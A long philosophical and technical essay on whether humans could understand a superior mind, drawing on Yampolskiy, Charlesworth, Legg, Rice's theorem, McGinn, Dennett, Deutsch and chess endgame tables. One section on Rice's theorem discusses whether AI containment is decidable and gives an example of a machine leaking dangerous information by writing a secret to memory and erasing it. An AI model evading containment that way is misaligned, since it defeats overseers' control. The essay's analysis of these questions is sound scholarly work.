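The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies similar reasoning to AI in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He claims that when a superintelligence acts in new and unrestricted domains, some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that there will be accurate explanations that no human can completely understand. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

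One of Yampolskiy's arguments is based on the number of states a mind can have. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, but there is no upper limit on how many a mind could have, so some possible minds have far more than any human mind. A human mind cannot have a separate state for each state of such a mind, because at least two of them would have to share one (the pigeonhole principle). Yampolskiy concludes that no human could fully understand such a mind.

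The conclusion follows only if understanding a system takes a separate mental state for each of the system's states, and a car's mechanical odometer shows that it doesn't. An odometer with six wheels has a million states, and one with enough wheels would have more states than any brain. A child could still understand it and work out the next reading from any given one, because each wheel moves forward by one when the wheel to its right passes from 9 to 0. The argument works only for a mind whose workings can't be captured by such a rule, and counting a mind's states doesn't show whether they can.

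Yampolskiy's argument from compression addresses this gap:

1. A useful explanation of a decision must be simpler than the system's complete model, but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
2. A string of digits can encode the model and the data behind any decision.
3. Some strings have no shorter encoding that preserves all their information.
4. So some decisions have no useful explanation.

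Some strings have no shorter encoding. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If every three-digit string had a shorter code, two of them would have to share one, and nobody could tell which string it stood for. Large savings are also rare. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 digits but only 2,047 strings of ten digits or fewer, so a code can shorten at most about one in 512 of the 20-digit strings by half or more.

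An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it.

The counting argument shows that incompressible strings exist and that most strings are nearly incompressible, but it does not show that an intelligent system's decisions are among them. A system learns by finding regularities in its data, and regularities make a string compressible. Being hard to compress is also not a sign of intelligence, since radio static is harder to compress than a chess program. A large AI model may well contain a great deal of detail that no short description captures, but establishing this requires evidence about the model itself.

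The argument also assumes that a good explanation preserves everything that contributed to the decision. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. Listing all the facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless, and he argues that a simpler explanation naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 contributed too.

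An explanation can leave facts out and still be exactly right about the decision. Suppose the network adds up points and approves any application that scores above zero. The applicant's income and debts together contribute −50 points, and the other 98 facts could add at most 30. Knowing this is enough to explain why the application failed and to see that no change to the other facts would have saved it. If those facts could have added 80 points, income and debts alone would not explain the decision. Real networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so an explainer cannot count on finding such a margin, though the compression theorem does not rule one out.

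Yampolskiy describes an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such a proof does not have to reproduce the program's search, and its length depends on the position. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of play. If he has three replies to each of the first 11 moves, there are 177,147 lines, and a person would need either a computer to check them or an idea that covers many lines at once. A machine could make only decisions that it can explain briefly, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then sometimes pass over the best one. This is a real drawback, but he gives no way to estimate how often it would occur.

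His comparison with classes of automata is about memory. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it cannot always check whether the closing brackets in a string match the opening ones. An automaton with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets between one and eleven, say four and nine. From then on it treats the two cases alike, so if it accepts nine closing brackets after nine opening ones, it also wrongly accepts nine after four. A machine with unlimited memory can avoid this mistake.

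Yampolskiy expects that people will similarly fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. He accepts that, with unlimited time, people would be in the same class of automata as the machine. In practice, he says, they can hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. This limit is a serious handicap for a person working in her head, but with a pencil she can tally any number of brackets. She can also understand the rule for matching them even if she loses count at ten.

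Another of Yampolskiy's formal arguments treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical way to check proofs leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions are unexplainable. He admits that translating decisions into conjectures need not preserve their meaning, and the argument fails at this step. Whenever a program reaches a decision, the record of its steps is a finite proof that the program reaches that decision from those inputs. The decision's correctness may be unprovable within a given system, but then the machine had no proof of it in that system either.

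### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel tried to apply his work to the human mind. He argued that either no computer program can accurately simulate the mind, or there is some true statement of arithmetic that the mind can never master. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) explains why this argument fails for real people. The argument requires a reasoner who never makes a mistake and who uses only formal rules of inference. People do make mistakes, and in experiments that asked participants to estimate magnitudes, a third were wrong by roughly 30,000%. A formal reasoner that accepted a single contradiction could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, but people contradict themselves without coming to believe everything.

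Charlesworth's own theorem allows for mistakes. It concerns halting problems, which are problems of determining whether a particular program will ever stop. Even a short program can pose a very hard halting problem. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. Proving that the program never stops requires proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

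The theorem relates an agent, A, to a piece of software, S. Roughly, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about how correctly S solves halting problems, then A can also correctly deduce that it settles some halting problem that S does not. Deducing something here means formally proving it, so Fermat's unproved assertion of 1637 would not count. An agent is any function that turns numbers into numbers, where the numbers encode questions and attempted proofs, so it can represent a person or a machine, and it may be fallible.

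Knowledge of S can give A an advantage over it, as a standard construction shows. Suppose A has proved that S never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none. A writes a program, D, that waits for S to answer the question "Will D stop?" and then does the opposite. If S answered yes, D would run for ever, and if S answered no, D would stop. Either answer would be wrong, so S never answers, and D waits for ever. A can therefore conclude that D never stops, a conclusion S cannot reach.

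Let S be a perfect simulation of A. S settles every halting problem that A settles, so A cannot correctly deduce that S misses one of them. By the theorem, A cannot correctly deduce the required facts about S. The same reasoning applies to a superior that settles all of A's halting problems and more. In his later paper, Charlesworth extends the argument with a related theorem, which he applies to individuals, finite groups of people and any other real-world entity. He concludes that either human cognition is not computational or people have a "blind spot" concerning their ability to comprehend it.

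This does limit what an engineer could prove about a system that surpassed her at everything. But the theorem concerns how correctly the system answers halting problems in general, and she could know what each part of the system does without those proofs. She could also check the system's own proofs one at a time. To get from the theorem to a limit on understanding, Charlesworth relies on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's thesis that a person does not really understand something until after teaching it to a computer. That standard is demanding, since chemists understand fire without having a program that reproduces the burning of any particular log.

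Yampolskiy cites the theorem and concludes that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. This also goes beyond what Charlesworth proved. A chess program that cannot prove anything general about its own reliability can still explain a sacrifice by showing that it forces mate.

### Legg's theorems on prediction

Hayek's argument applies to a superior mind only if greater intelligence requires greater complexity. Better chess play does not require it, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a program far simpler than his brain. But Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that a similar requirement does hold for a very ambitious kind of prediction.

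Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. The predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity.

A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a billion coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. But every predictor also has a sequence on which it is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction. For the predictor that always predicts 0, this sequence is all 1s. The program needs only the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence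 is hardly more complex than the predictor.

Legg uses this to prove the following for every whole number n:

- Any predictor that can learn all computable sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity greater than n minus a fixed constant.
- Such a predictor exists, with a complexity no greater than n plus a term that grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.

The lower limit has a short proof. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it always predicts wrongly must have a complexity above n. That sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity cannot be much below n.

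A further theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. In any consistent formal system that can express the claim that a given predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, there is some number m such that no true claim of this form can be proved when n is greater than m. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one for a particular n, then outputs the predictor that the proof is about. The program barely grows as n increases, because writing n = 1,000,000 in binary takes only 20 digits. For large enough n, it would be a short description of a predictor that, by the lower limit, has no short description, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, and a thousand binary digits encode only 125 characters of ordinary text.

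His recipe for building one of these predictors is nevertheless easy to understand. Of all the programs up to n digits long, some number h go on writing digits forever. At each step, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have written one digit more than the data so far contains. It then picks one whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next digit. The programs that eventually stop writing drop out, and from some point on the prediction is always right. The hard part is finding h, which no general method can compute. Someone who guessed h correctly would fully understand the principle of her predictor, but for large n she could not prove that it worked.

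The theorems are about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg shows that those slow sequences cause the difficulty. One fixed, simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps from some point on. That predictor is useless in practice because, after seeing 100 digits, it runs every program of up to 100 digits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, which could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

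A practical system has to predict sequences that the world can produce in a reasonable time, and do so quickly from limited data. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors and studying how fast the predictors learn, but notes that this makes the analysis much harder. His theorems leave open how complex such a system must be. He also predicts that work on very general predictors will at some point have to become mainly experimental, because complex theories are hard to analyse. He may be right, but this is a judgement about what researchers can manage, since a long program with well-separated parts can be easier to follow than a short, tangled one.

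### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of a program's input and output, such as always giving the correct product of two numbers. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

No general test can determine whether a program multiplies correctly, because such a test would solve the halting problem. Given any program Q, one can write a calculator program that first runs Q and, if Q stops, multiplies the two numbers it was given. The calculator works if and only if Q stops, so testing the calculator would show whether Q stops. If Q searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops when it finds one, the test would have settled the theorem centuries before it was proved.

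In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent, or whether it will refrain from harming humans. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes the argument. Rice's theorem applies only to what Fox calls semantic traits, which depend on what a machine computes. If two machines give the same outputs for the same inputs, either both have such a trait or neither does. Intelligence probably also depends on how a machine computes. People would be less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it gave the same answers but took a year over each one. If intelligence requires some minimum speed, Rice's theorem does not settle whether it is decidable.

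Fox has found a gap in the proof, but he has not shown that a test for intelligence exists. He points out that some traits outside the scope of Rice's theorem are undecidable too, such as having a given number of states and halting on every input. His treatment of containment helps an engineer even less. Alfonseca and colleagues define a contained machine by the harmlessness of its outputs, which is a semantic trait. Fox also requires that the machine not leak dangerous information while it works, for example by writing a secret in its memory and then erasing it. This stricter definition takes containment outside the theorem, but the engineer still wants to know whether the outputs are harmless, and no test can decide that for every machine.

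An engineer does not need a test that works for every program. As Fox stresses, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides every case, but leaves open whether people can decide particular cases. An engineer who wants a reliable calculator can write one that multiplies the way schools teach, prove that it always gives the correct product, and refuse to use any program without such a proof. She will reject some programs that would have worked. The cases she cannot decide are a problem for her only if she has to accept whatever program someone hands her or an automatic search finds.

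### A machine that explains the brain

None of these limits is unique to humans. If Hayek was right, a brain complex enough to explain ours would be unable to explain itself. A superintelligence could not decide every halting problem either, since on current physics, as Fox argues, no machine can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. The limits that survive are on complete and exact explanation, and they apply to some very simple things as well as to superior minds. A person who cannot explain a system completely and exactly can still know the principle by which it works, which of its parts matter for a given result, and what would happen if one of them failed.

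Hayek thought that knowledge of the principle might even be enough to get the details with the help of a machine. *The Sensory Order* allows that people who understood in general how the brain works could, without contradiction, build one that fully reproduced a brain's action and predicted what it would do in different circumstances. He compared this to building a calculating machine to solve new problems. Its makers cannot strictly say in advance what the results will be, only that they will follow from the principles built into the machine. A machine that reproduced a brain would give people exact predictions of a mind they could not follow in detail. They would rely on it as they rely on a calculator, and their confidence in its predictions would depend on how well they understood its principle.

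## Whether there are ideas no human could grasp

Hayek's limit would apply to any brain, because it depends only on complexity. Other philosophers have argued for a limit that depends on the kind of mind. They think some true theories may be beyond every human, much as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee, although a different kind of mind could grasp them. Colin McGinn named this supposed inability cognitive closure. If people are cognitively closed to the principle by which a superior mind works, teaching will not help them understand it, whereas the medieval reader of the air-conditioner sketch needed only some physics.

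### The case for closure

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a kind of mind closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot. Things that a mind is closed to can still be real and natural, as electrons are whether or not monkeys can think about them.

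Jerry Fodor (1983) called the same idea epistemic boundedness, and he thought it would hold for any mind at all. Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's argument in four steps:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure. Fodor remarks that things without any, such as bricks, do not learn.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can entertain only some beliefs.
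3. A mind that can entertain only some beliefs is closed to some significant truths.
4. So human minds are closed to some significant truths.

Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from his work on language. He holds that children learn grammar from very little evidence because an inborn faculty limits the grammars they consider. The same faculty would keep them from learning an alien language with a different kind of grammar the way they learn their own. He supposes that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which lets them reach some theories but not others. Chomsky calls a question a problem if people could in principle answer it, and a mystery if they could not. Heredity, for example, was a problem even before anyone knew about DNA. Neither he nor Fodor claims to be able to draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

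McGinn's example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people have only two ways to look for that property and neither can find it. Through introspection they observe their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and by studying the brain they observe tissue and signals but not the experience. He later conjectured that people understand things only by breaking them into elements and finding laws by which the elements combine, and that consciousness cannot be analyzed this way. Vlerick replies that economics and epidemiology, which rely on statistics, do not seem to fit that description of human thought either.

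### What the chimpanzee and the child show

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people cannot, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot. McGinn compares people who puzzle over consciousness to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. Both comparisons hold only if a superior mind would exceed an adult human's in much the way that an adult human's exceeds an ape's or a young child's.

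Chimpanzees are a better example of a permanent limit than children, who can grow up to understand relativity. No training has brought a chimpanzee anywhere near understanding quantum theory. But in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Daniel Dennett (1991) points out that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons either, and is not baffled by them. People do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for a real example of a creature that can definitely understand a question but could never understand the answer.

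McGinn described an imaginary creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, as David Hume wrongly believed of human ideas. Such a creature could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules, because it has never seen one. Nothing in this description is contradictory, so a mind closed to certain ideas in this way is at least conceivable. Dennett agrees that there could in principle be things people will never understand, but he objects that McGinn concluded consciousness was one of them without examining the concepts researchers were developing to explain it.

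Dennett's point about the monkey applies only to questions that people can ask. If there are questions that no human can frame, people will not be baffled by them, just as the monkey is not baffled by electrons. The fact that people are not baffled is therefore no evidence that such questions do not exist.

Dennett also uses the theory of language against Chomsky and Fodor, who both marvelled that a speaker can understand an unlimited number of sentences. If people can understand them all, he asks, why not the sentences that state the answer to a supposed mystery? He moves too quickly from grammar to meaning. Anyone who speaks English can parse "every group of prime order is cyclic", but only someone who has learnt some algebra knows what it means. Algebra teachers can define its terms in simpler words, and those words in simpler ones still. The dispute is over whether such a chain of definitions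 can connect every true theory to what people already understand.

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) test the argument from evolution by imagining alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reasoned that humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum states, because human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Human brains have not changed much since then, but people now understand both. So people can understand a theory even if it is remote from anything our ancestors needed.

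The story doesn't show that humans can grasp every idea. The anthropologists might have been wrong about curved space-time but right about something else. The historical record is bound to look encouraging, because we can list the strange ideas that people have mastered, but nobody could list those that people are unable to think of.

### Different ways to think of the same thing

Vlerick accepts the first two steps of Fodor's argument but rejects the third. He argues that a limit on how a mind can represent things need not limit which things it can represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses numerical coordinates, and the other divides space into frames and subdivides those. On a line one metre long, the first might say that a point lies 0.7 metres from the left end. The second would say that it is in the right half, then in the left half of that, then in the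 right half of that. After ten halvings, the second creature has located the point to within a millimetre, and it can keep halving to get as much precision as it likes, even if it cannot think in decimals.

Fodor based the third step on his belief that all simple concepts, including that of a proton, are inborn, and that people can form new concepts only by combining those they already have. Nothing guarantees that these inborn concepts are enough for a true science. But the theory implies that Aristotle was born with the makings of the concept of a proton, which is hard to believe, and without the theory the third step has little support. Vlerick's reply shows that closure does not follow from having a limited brain. There may still be things that no human way of thinking can represent, and Vlerick does not claim otherwise.

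### Having a theory without being able to picture it

Boudry and his co-authors distinguish two things that people might lack. Representational access is the ability to develop an accurate scientific description of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding is an immediate, intuitive grasp of that description. They give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, which people can describe accurately but can't grasp intuitively.

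Nobody can picture a tesseract as they picture a cube, but its parts are easy to count. Dragging a square at right angles to itself produces a cube, and dragging a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The tesseract has all of these twice, once where the cube starts and once where it stops. As the cube moves, each corner also traces an edge and each edge traces a face. So the tesseract has 16 corners, 32 edges (12 + 12 + 8) and 24 faces (6 + 6 + 12). The same method works in any higher number of dimensions.

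Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet Richard Feynman, a leading expert on it, said that nobody understands it. Part of the difficulty is that the theory works with quantities called amplitudes, which can be negative or complex and whose squared magnitudes give probabilities. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. With either route open alone, the chance of detecting the particle is ¼. With both open, the amplitudes cancel and the chance is zero. The arithmetic is simple, but even a physicist may still find it bizarre that opening a second route stops the particle from arriving.

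Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that people might find the true theory of something and be unable to grasp it intuitively. They use this distinction against McGinn, who concludes that people cannot reach the true theory of consciousness at all. He cites as evidence that the subject makes the head spin and is "numbingly difficult to make sense of". This suggests at most that people would not find the theory intuitive if they had it.

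The objection succeeds against McGinn's argument from bewilderment, but it is less reassuring to someone who hopes to understand a superior mind. Boudry and colleagues say that closure is far less interesting if it means only that some theories will be very hard to comprehend, since modern physics has made such theories familiar. But people who can calculate with a theory without otherwise understanding it may get little from it beyond predictions.

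How much they would lose depends on what kind of understanding is missing. Someone who has followed the count of the tesseract's edges can explain why there are 32 and work out what would change if the starting shape were a pyramid. That meets the philosophers' test of understanding described earlier, even without a mental picture. Someone who had only looked up the number 32 would be much worse off. Both have an accurate representation, so representational access is possible with or without understanding.

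Intuition can also improve. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often knows what sort of result to expect before calculating it and can sense when an answer is wrong. Physicists develop this intuition partly through analogies, and one analogy can rest on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired horizontally from a high mountain. Rutherford's picture turned out to be wrong in important ways, but students still learn it on the way to a better one. People have also grown used to claims that seemed absurd at first, such as that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

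### Minds with tools

Arguments that some ideas are beyond human grasp usually concern one brain working alone. Dennett observes that the brains we were born with could probably not grasp even long division without pencil and paper. McGinn compared mental abilities to physical ones, saying that people walk easily, swim with effort and should not attempt to fly, but Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes.

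McGinn could reply that tools only add power, that his mysteries call for a different kind of thought, and that no computer, however fast, will produce a concept its user cannot form. Vlerick answers that tools also change how people think. Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. Albert Einstein came to think of them differently with the help of mathematics and other scientists' observations, so the limit Kant described applied only to the unaided mind.

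Another of Vlerick's examples shows how uneven this help can be. A colour-blind man can learn to pick out red things by having his wife tell him which ones are red. He then sorts them correctly but does not know what they have in common, and he will not notice if she misleads him. An instrument that measures wavelengths would help him more, because he could use it to find out how and why the light from a ripe strawberry differs from the light from a leaf, though he still would not know what red looks like. Tools may therefore give people the right answers, the reasons for them, or only part of each.

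The philosopher Andy Clark makes the bolder claim that cognitive tools make the scope of human understanding potentially unlimited. People use their tools to build better ones, and he thinks each round turns them into a different thinking system, such as a group of people working with artificial intelligence. He takes seriously the worry that people might gain ever more control over the world while losing any satisfying grasp of why their methods work. But if people have to become a different thinking system to understand something, they cannot understand it as they are now.

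Boudry and colleagues make a similar case for groups. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists used an enormous accelerator to discover the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientific community does. The example does not settle the harder case raised earlier, in which nobody knows how the parts fit together, because many physicists can explain in outline what the accelerator did, what the detectors recorded and why the result pointed to a new particle.

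### Walls, swamps and the burden of proof

Boudry and colleagues think that inquiry is more likely to slow gradually, as if in a swamp, than to hit the sudden wall that talk of closure suggests. Each step would take more effort than the last, but progress would never become impossible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that every advance in science makes the next one harder.

For anyone with limited resources, growing difficulty can block progress as effectively as an absolute limit. Suppose that the first advance in some field takes one researcher a year, and that each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. The thirtieth advance takes about 540 million years of work, which ten million researchers could do in 54 years. The fortieth would take them about 55,000 years, so the field would in effect come to a stop even though no particular advance is impossible.

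Boudry and colleagues also argue that anyone who claims people can never solve some problem must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring them any closer to solving it. McGinn would also need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds are unsuited to explaining it, and by his own account he cannot have that knowledge.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says that a particular problem is hopeless. But hardly any claim of closure could meet this standard, even a true one, because nobody can survey every future tool. Optimists can't show that a suitable tool will turn up, either. Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories, and conclude only that it is too early to say they never will.

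### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks the matter can be settled. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejects the worry that artificial minds might come to stand to people as people stand to insects. His argument runs as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer that has a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
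3. The human brain has such a set.
4. So, given enough time and memory, people can think anything that any other mind can think.
5. Technology can give them as much speed and memory as the other mind has.

Rees objects that the other mind would differ in kind, so extra speed and memory would not help us understand it. Deutsch, who calls people "universal explainers", answers that this amounts to saying the world cannot be explained, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He argues that computers can close any gap in speed and memory, and he sees no good reason to believe in any other kind of gap.

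Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, whereas a person has limited memory and a limited lifespan. Deutsch acknowledges such limits in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that some route-planning problems would take any brain longer than the age of the universe to solve, and that no computer could hold enough information to simulate the whole universe. He distinguishes these limits from limits on which computations a machine can perform at all. Computer scientists have good reason to do the same, but both kinds of limit constrain a person who needs an answer.

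Deutsch replies that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The computer would have to become part of a person's thinking, and nobody yet knows how to do that. If she only handed the work to the computer, she would still have to understand what came out.

### Whether the person understands or the notebook does

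Even with unlimited time, carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules let him write sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding the questions or the answers. Similarly, a programmer could trace Deep Blue's code for a thousand years to find a move and still not know what the move is for.

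Some philosophers respond that the whole system understands Chinese, meaning the man together with his rules and notes. Suppose they are right, and a person could work through all the thoughts of a superior mind in an enormous notebook. The whole system would then understand those thoughts, but she would not. She could only use them to answer a question of her own by going back to the notebook and following the steps again. People can usually think further with what they work out on paper. When Einstein did a calculation on paper, he read the result, saw what it meant for his problem and went on thinking.

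Deutsch's interview contains a better answer than the notebook. Suppose somebody lacks the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight. That part would affect the rest of her brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and adjusted the right chemicals could replace it, and she would then have the insight herself. If thinking is computation, this seems correct, and it means that for every idea, some possible modification would let a human grasp it. But this again gives the understanding to a rebuilt person and does not help her as she is.

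Deutsch guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, although he thinks this would be highly immoral. If he is right, chimpanzees fail to understand quantum theory because of their mental software, and comparing humans with them gives no evidence of a limit built into human hardware. But suitable hardware would not be enough, because chimpanzees would still never understand quantum theory unless someone else rewired their brains. People might also need a superior mind to rewire their brains before they could follow its ideas.

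So the argument needs another premise, that human software, unlike an ape's, can already reach every explanation. Deutsch believes this. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinkers create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. That may be true, but two thinkers who use the same method can still differ in which guesses ever occur to them. The theory of computation does not settle Fodor's claim, which was about this difference.

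### People who cannot read a driving licence

Patel pressed Deutsch on the large differences in ability among people. He said that 21% to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing if everyone is a universal explainer.

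Deutsch said that people who cannot read a licence could still learn quantum computing, unless they have serious brain damage. He argued that they make up too large a share of the population to have defective hardware, so the cause must be software, which for him includes people's interests and their whole way of thinking. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learnt languages that they had never wanted to speak. He thought that people who cannot read a licence might likewise have to absorb a good deal of an unfamiliar culture before they could start on quantum computing.

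Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about what one would expect if the same person took the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unknown trait the twins share might affect how adults treat them, and that this treatment might produce the similar scores. He admitted that the software theory does not yet explain the result, but said that the hardware theory does not either.

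His suggestion is possible, but he had no candidate for the trait, and a critic could reasonably prefer the simpler view that the twins' brains are alike. For practical purposes, it matters little which of them is right. If a man fails to understand quantum computing because of childhood habits of thought that no teacher knows how to change, he is no closer to understanding it than if the cause were genetic. Deutsch can maintain that the man could learn it under some circumstances, but the claim is very hard to test as long as nobody can say what those circumstances are.

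### Explicable to whom

Deutsch's other conclusion, that a difference in kind would make the world inexplicable, confuses what people can't explain with what no mind could explain. McGinn holds that consciousness has a natural explanation, which a different kind of mind might find easy. On this view the world is explicable, but not entirely by us. To get from "someone could explain it" to "people could explain it", Deutsch has to assume that people are universal explainers, which is what he set out to show.

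Patel asked Deutsch whether he had a strong reason to think that there are no insoluble problems. Deutsch said he had no proof, and that no experiment could refute his theory. He objects that any claim of insolubility is a bad explanation, because someone could make the same claim about anything. He might as well say that a robot had replaced Patel a minute ago and was reciting a prepared script. A claim that something is impossible must explain why to be worth taking seriously. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, since they can prove that no general method decides them.

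This is a good rule for choosing which theories to work with, and it counts against people who call a question unanswerable merely because they are stuck. But it does not make the claim false. If human minds cannot grasp something, they might not be able to grasp why. McGinn also tried to meet the demand by offering reasons why consciousness in particular should be beyond us. Those reasons may be weak, but they do not apply equally well to everything.

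Deutsch says that if the laws of physics contained a function whose values nobody could compute, physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties. They could understand the laws without being able to make every prediction. So one kind of unanswerable question need not prevent understanding.

### Possible in principle

The parties disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they have made concessions. Dennett accepts that some things may remain beyond human comprehension, as do Boudry and colleagues, and Deutsch accepts that people run out of time and memory. They still disagree about whether a person can understand something if she would need unlimited time and aids to do it.

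An explanation could be ten billion pages long, with each page as clear as a good textbook. A person who read a hundred pages a day for seventy years would finish about one four-thousandth of it. For Deutsch, the explanation is still within human reach, because only speed and memory stand in the way and people can in principle acquire more of both. A critic will say that nobody understands it until somebody finds a version short enough to take in, as people have sometimes done with proofs found by machines. There may be no such version, and universality does not guarantee one. It implies only that each page would make sense to a reader who reached it and could remember the earlier pages.

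## Learning from and checking stronger systems in games and mathematics

Chess players have already met answers that are complete and correct but that nobody could shorten into something a person can use. The answers are in endgame tables, which record perfect play when only a few pieces remain. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who helped to create the Unix operating system, built such tables in the 1970s and 1980s by working backwards from checkmate:

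1. The program lists every arrangement of the pieces and marks those in which Black is already checkmated.
2. It marks every position in which White is to move and can reach a marked position.
3. It marks every position in which Black is to move, has at least one legal move, and can reach only marked positions.
4. It goes on marking White's and Black's positions in turn until it finds no new ones.

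White can force a win from every marked position. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most 64⁵ ways, or about a billion, which is few enough for a computer to work through. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow this procedure and check any entry against the entries for the positions one move away.

Players learned from the tables, but only in part. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook when Thompson's table played the defence. He started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, and failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allowed. After some study he tried again from another position that perfect play wins in 31 moves. He captured the rook on the 50th move, so he had learned enough to win but still played far less efficiently than the table.

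The endgame of two bishops against a knight proved harder. Players had long believed that the knight could often draw, until Thompson's table showed that the bishops usually win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie discussed the tables in a 1985 essay because masters could not put the winning moves into concepts. They knew that the moves won and exactly how the machine had found them, but they still didn't know what any particular move was for.

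The tables also show that an object can be easy to compress and still hard to understand. A short program generates the whole table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But a player at the board cannot run that program in her head. She needs a rule she can apply in a few minutes, such as "drive the king into a corner", and the program does not contain one. Such a rule may still exist, although the masters did not find one.

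### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A full game of chess has far too many positions to list in a table, so a program that plays well from any position must rely on regularities, some of which people might be able to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues recovered many human chess concepts from the trained network, which shows that AlphaZero had independently learned some of the same ideas as people.

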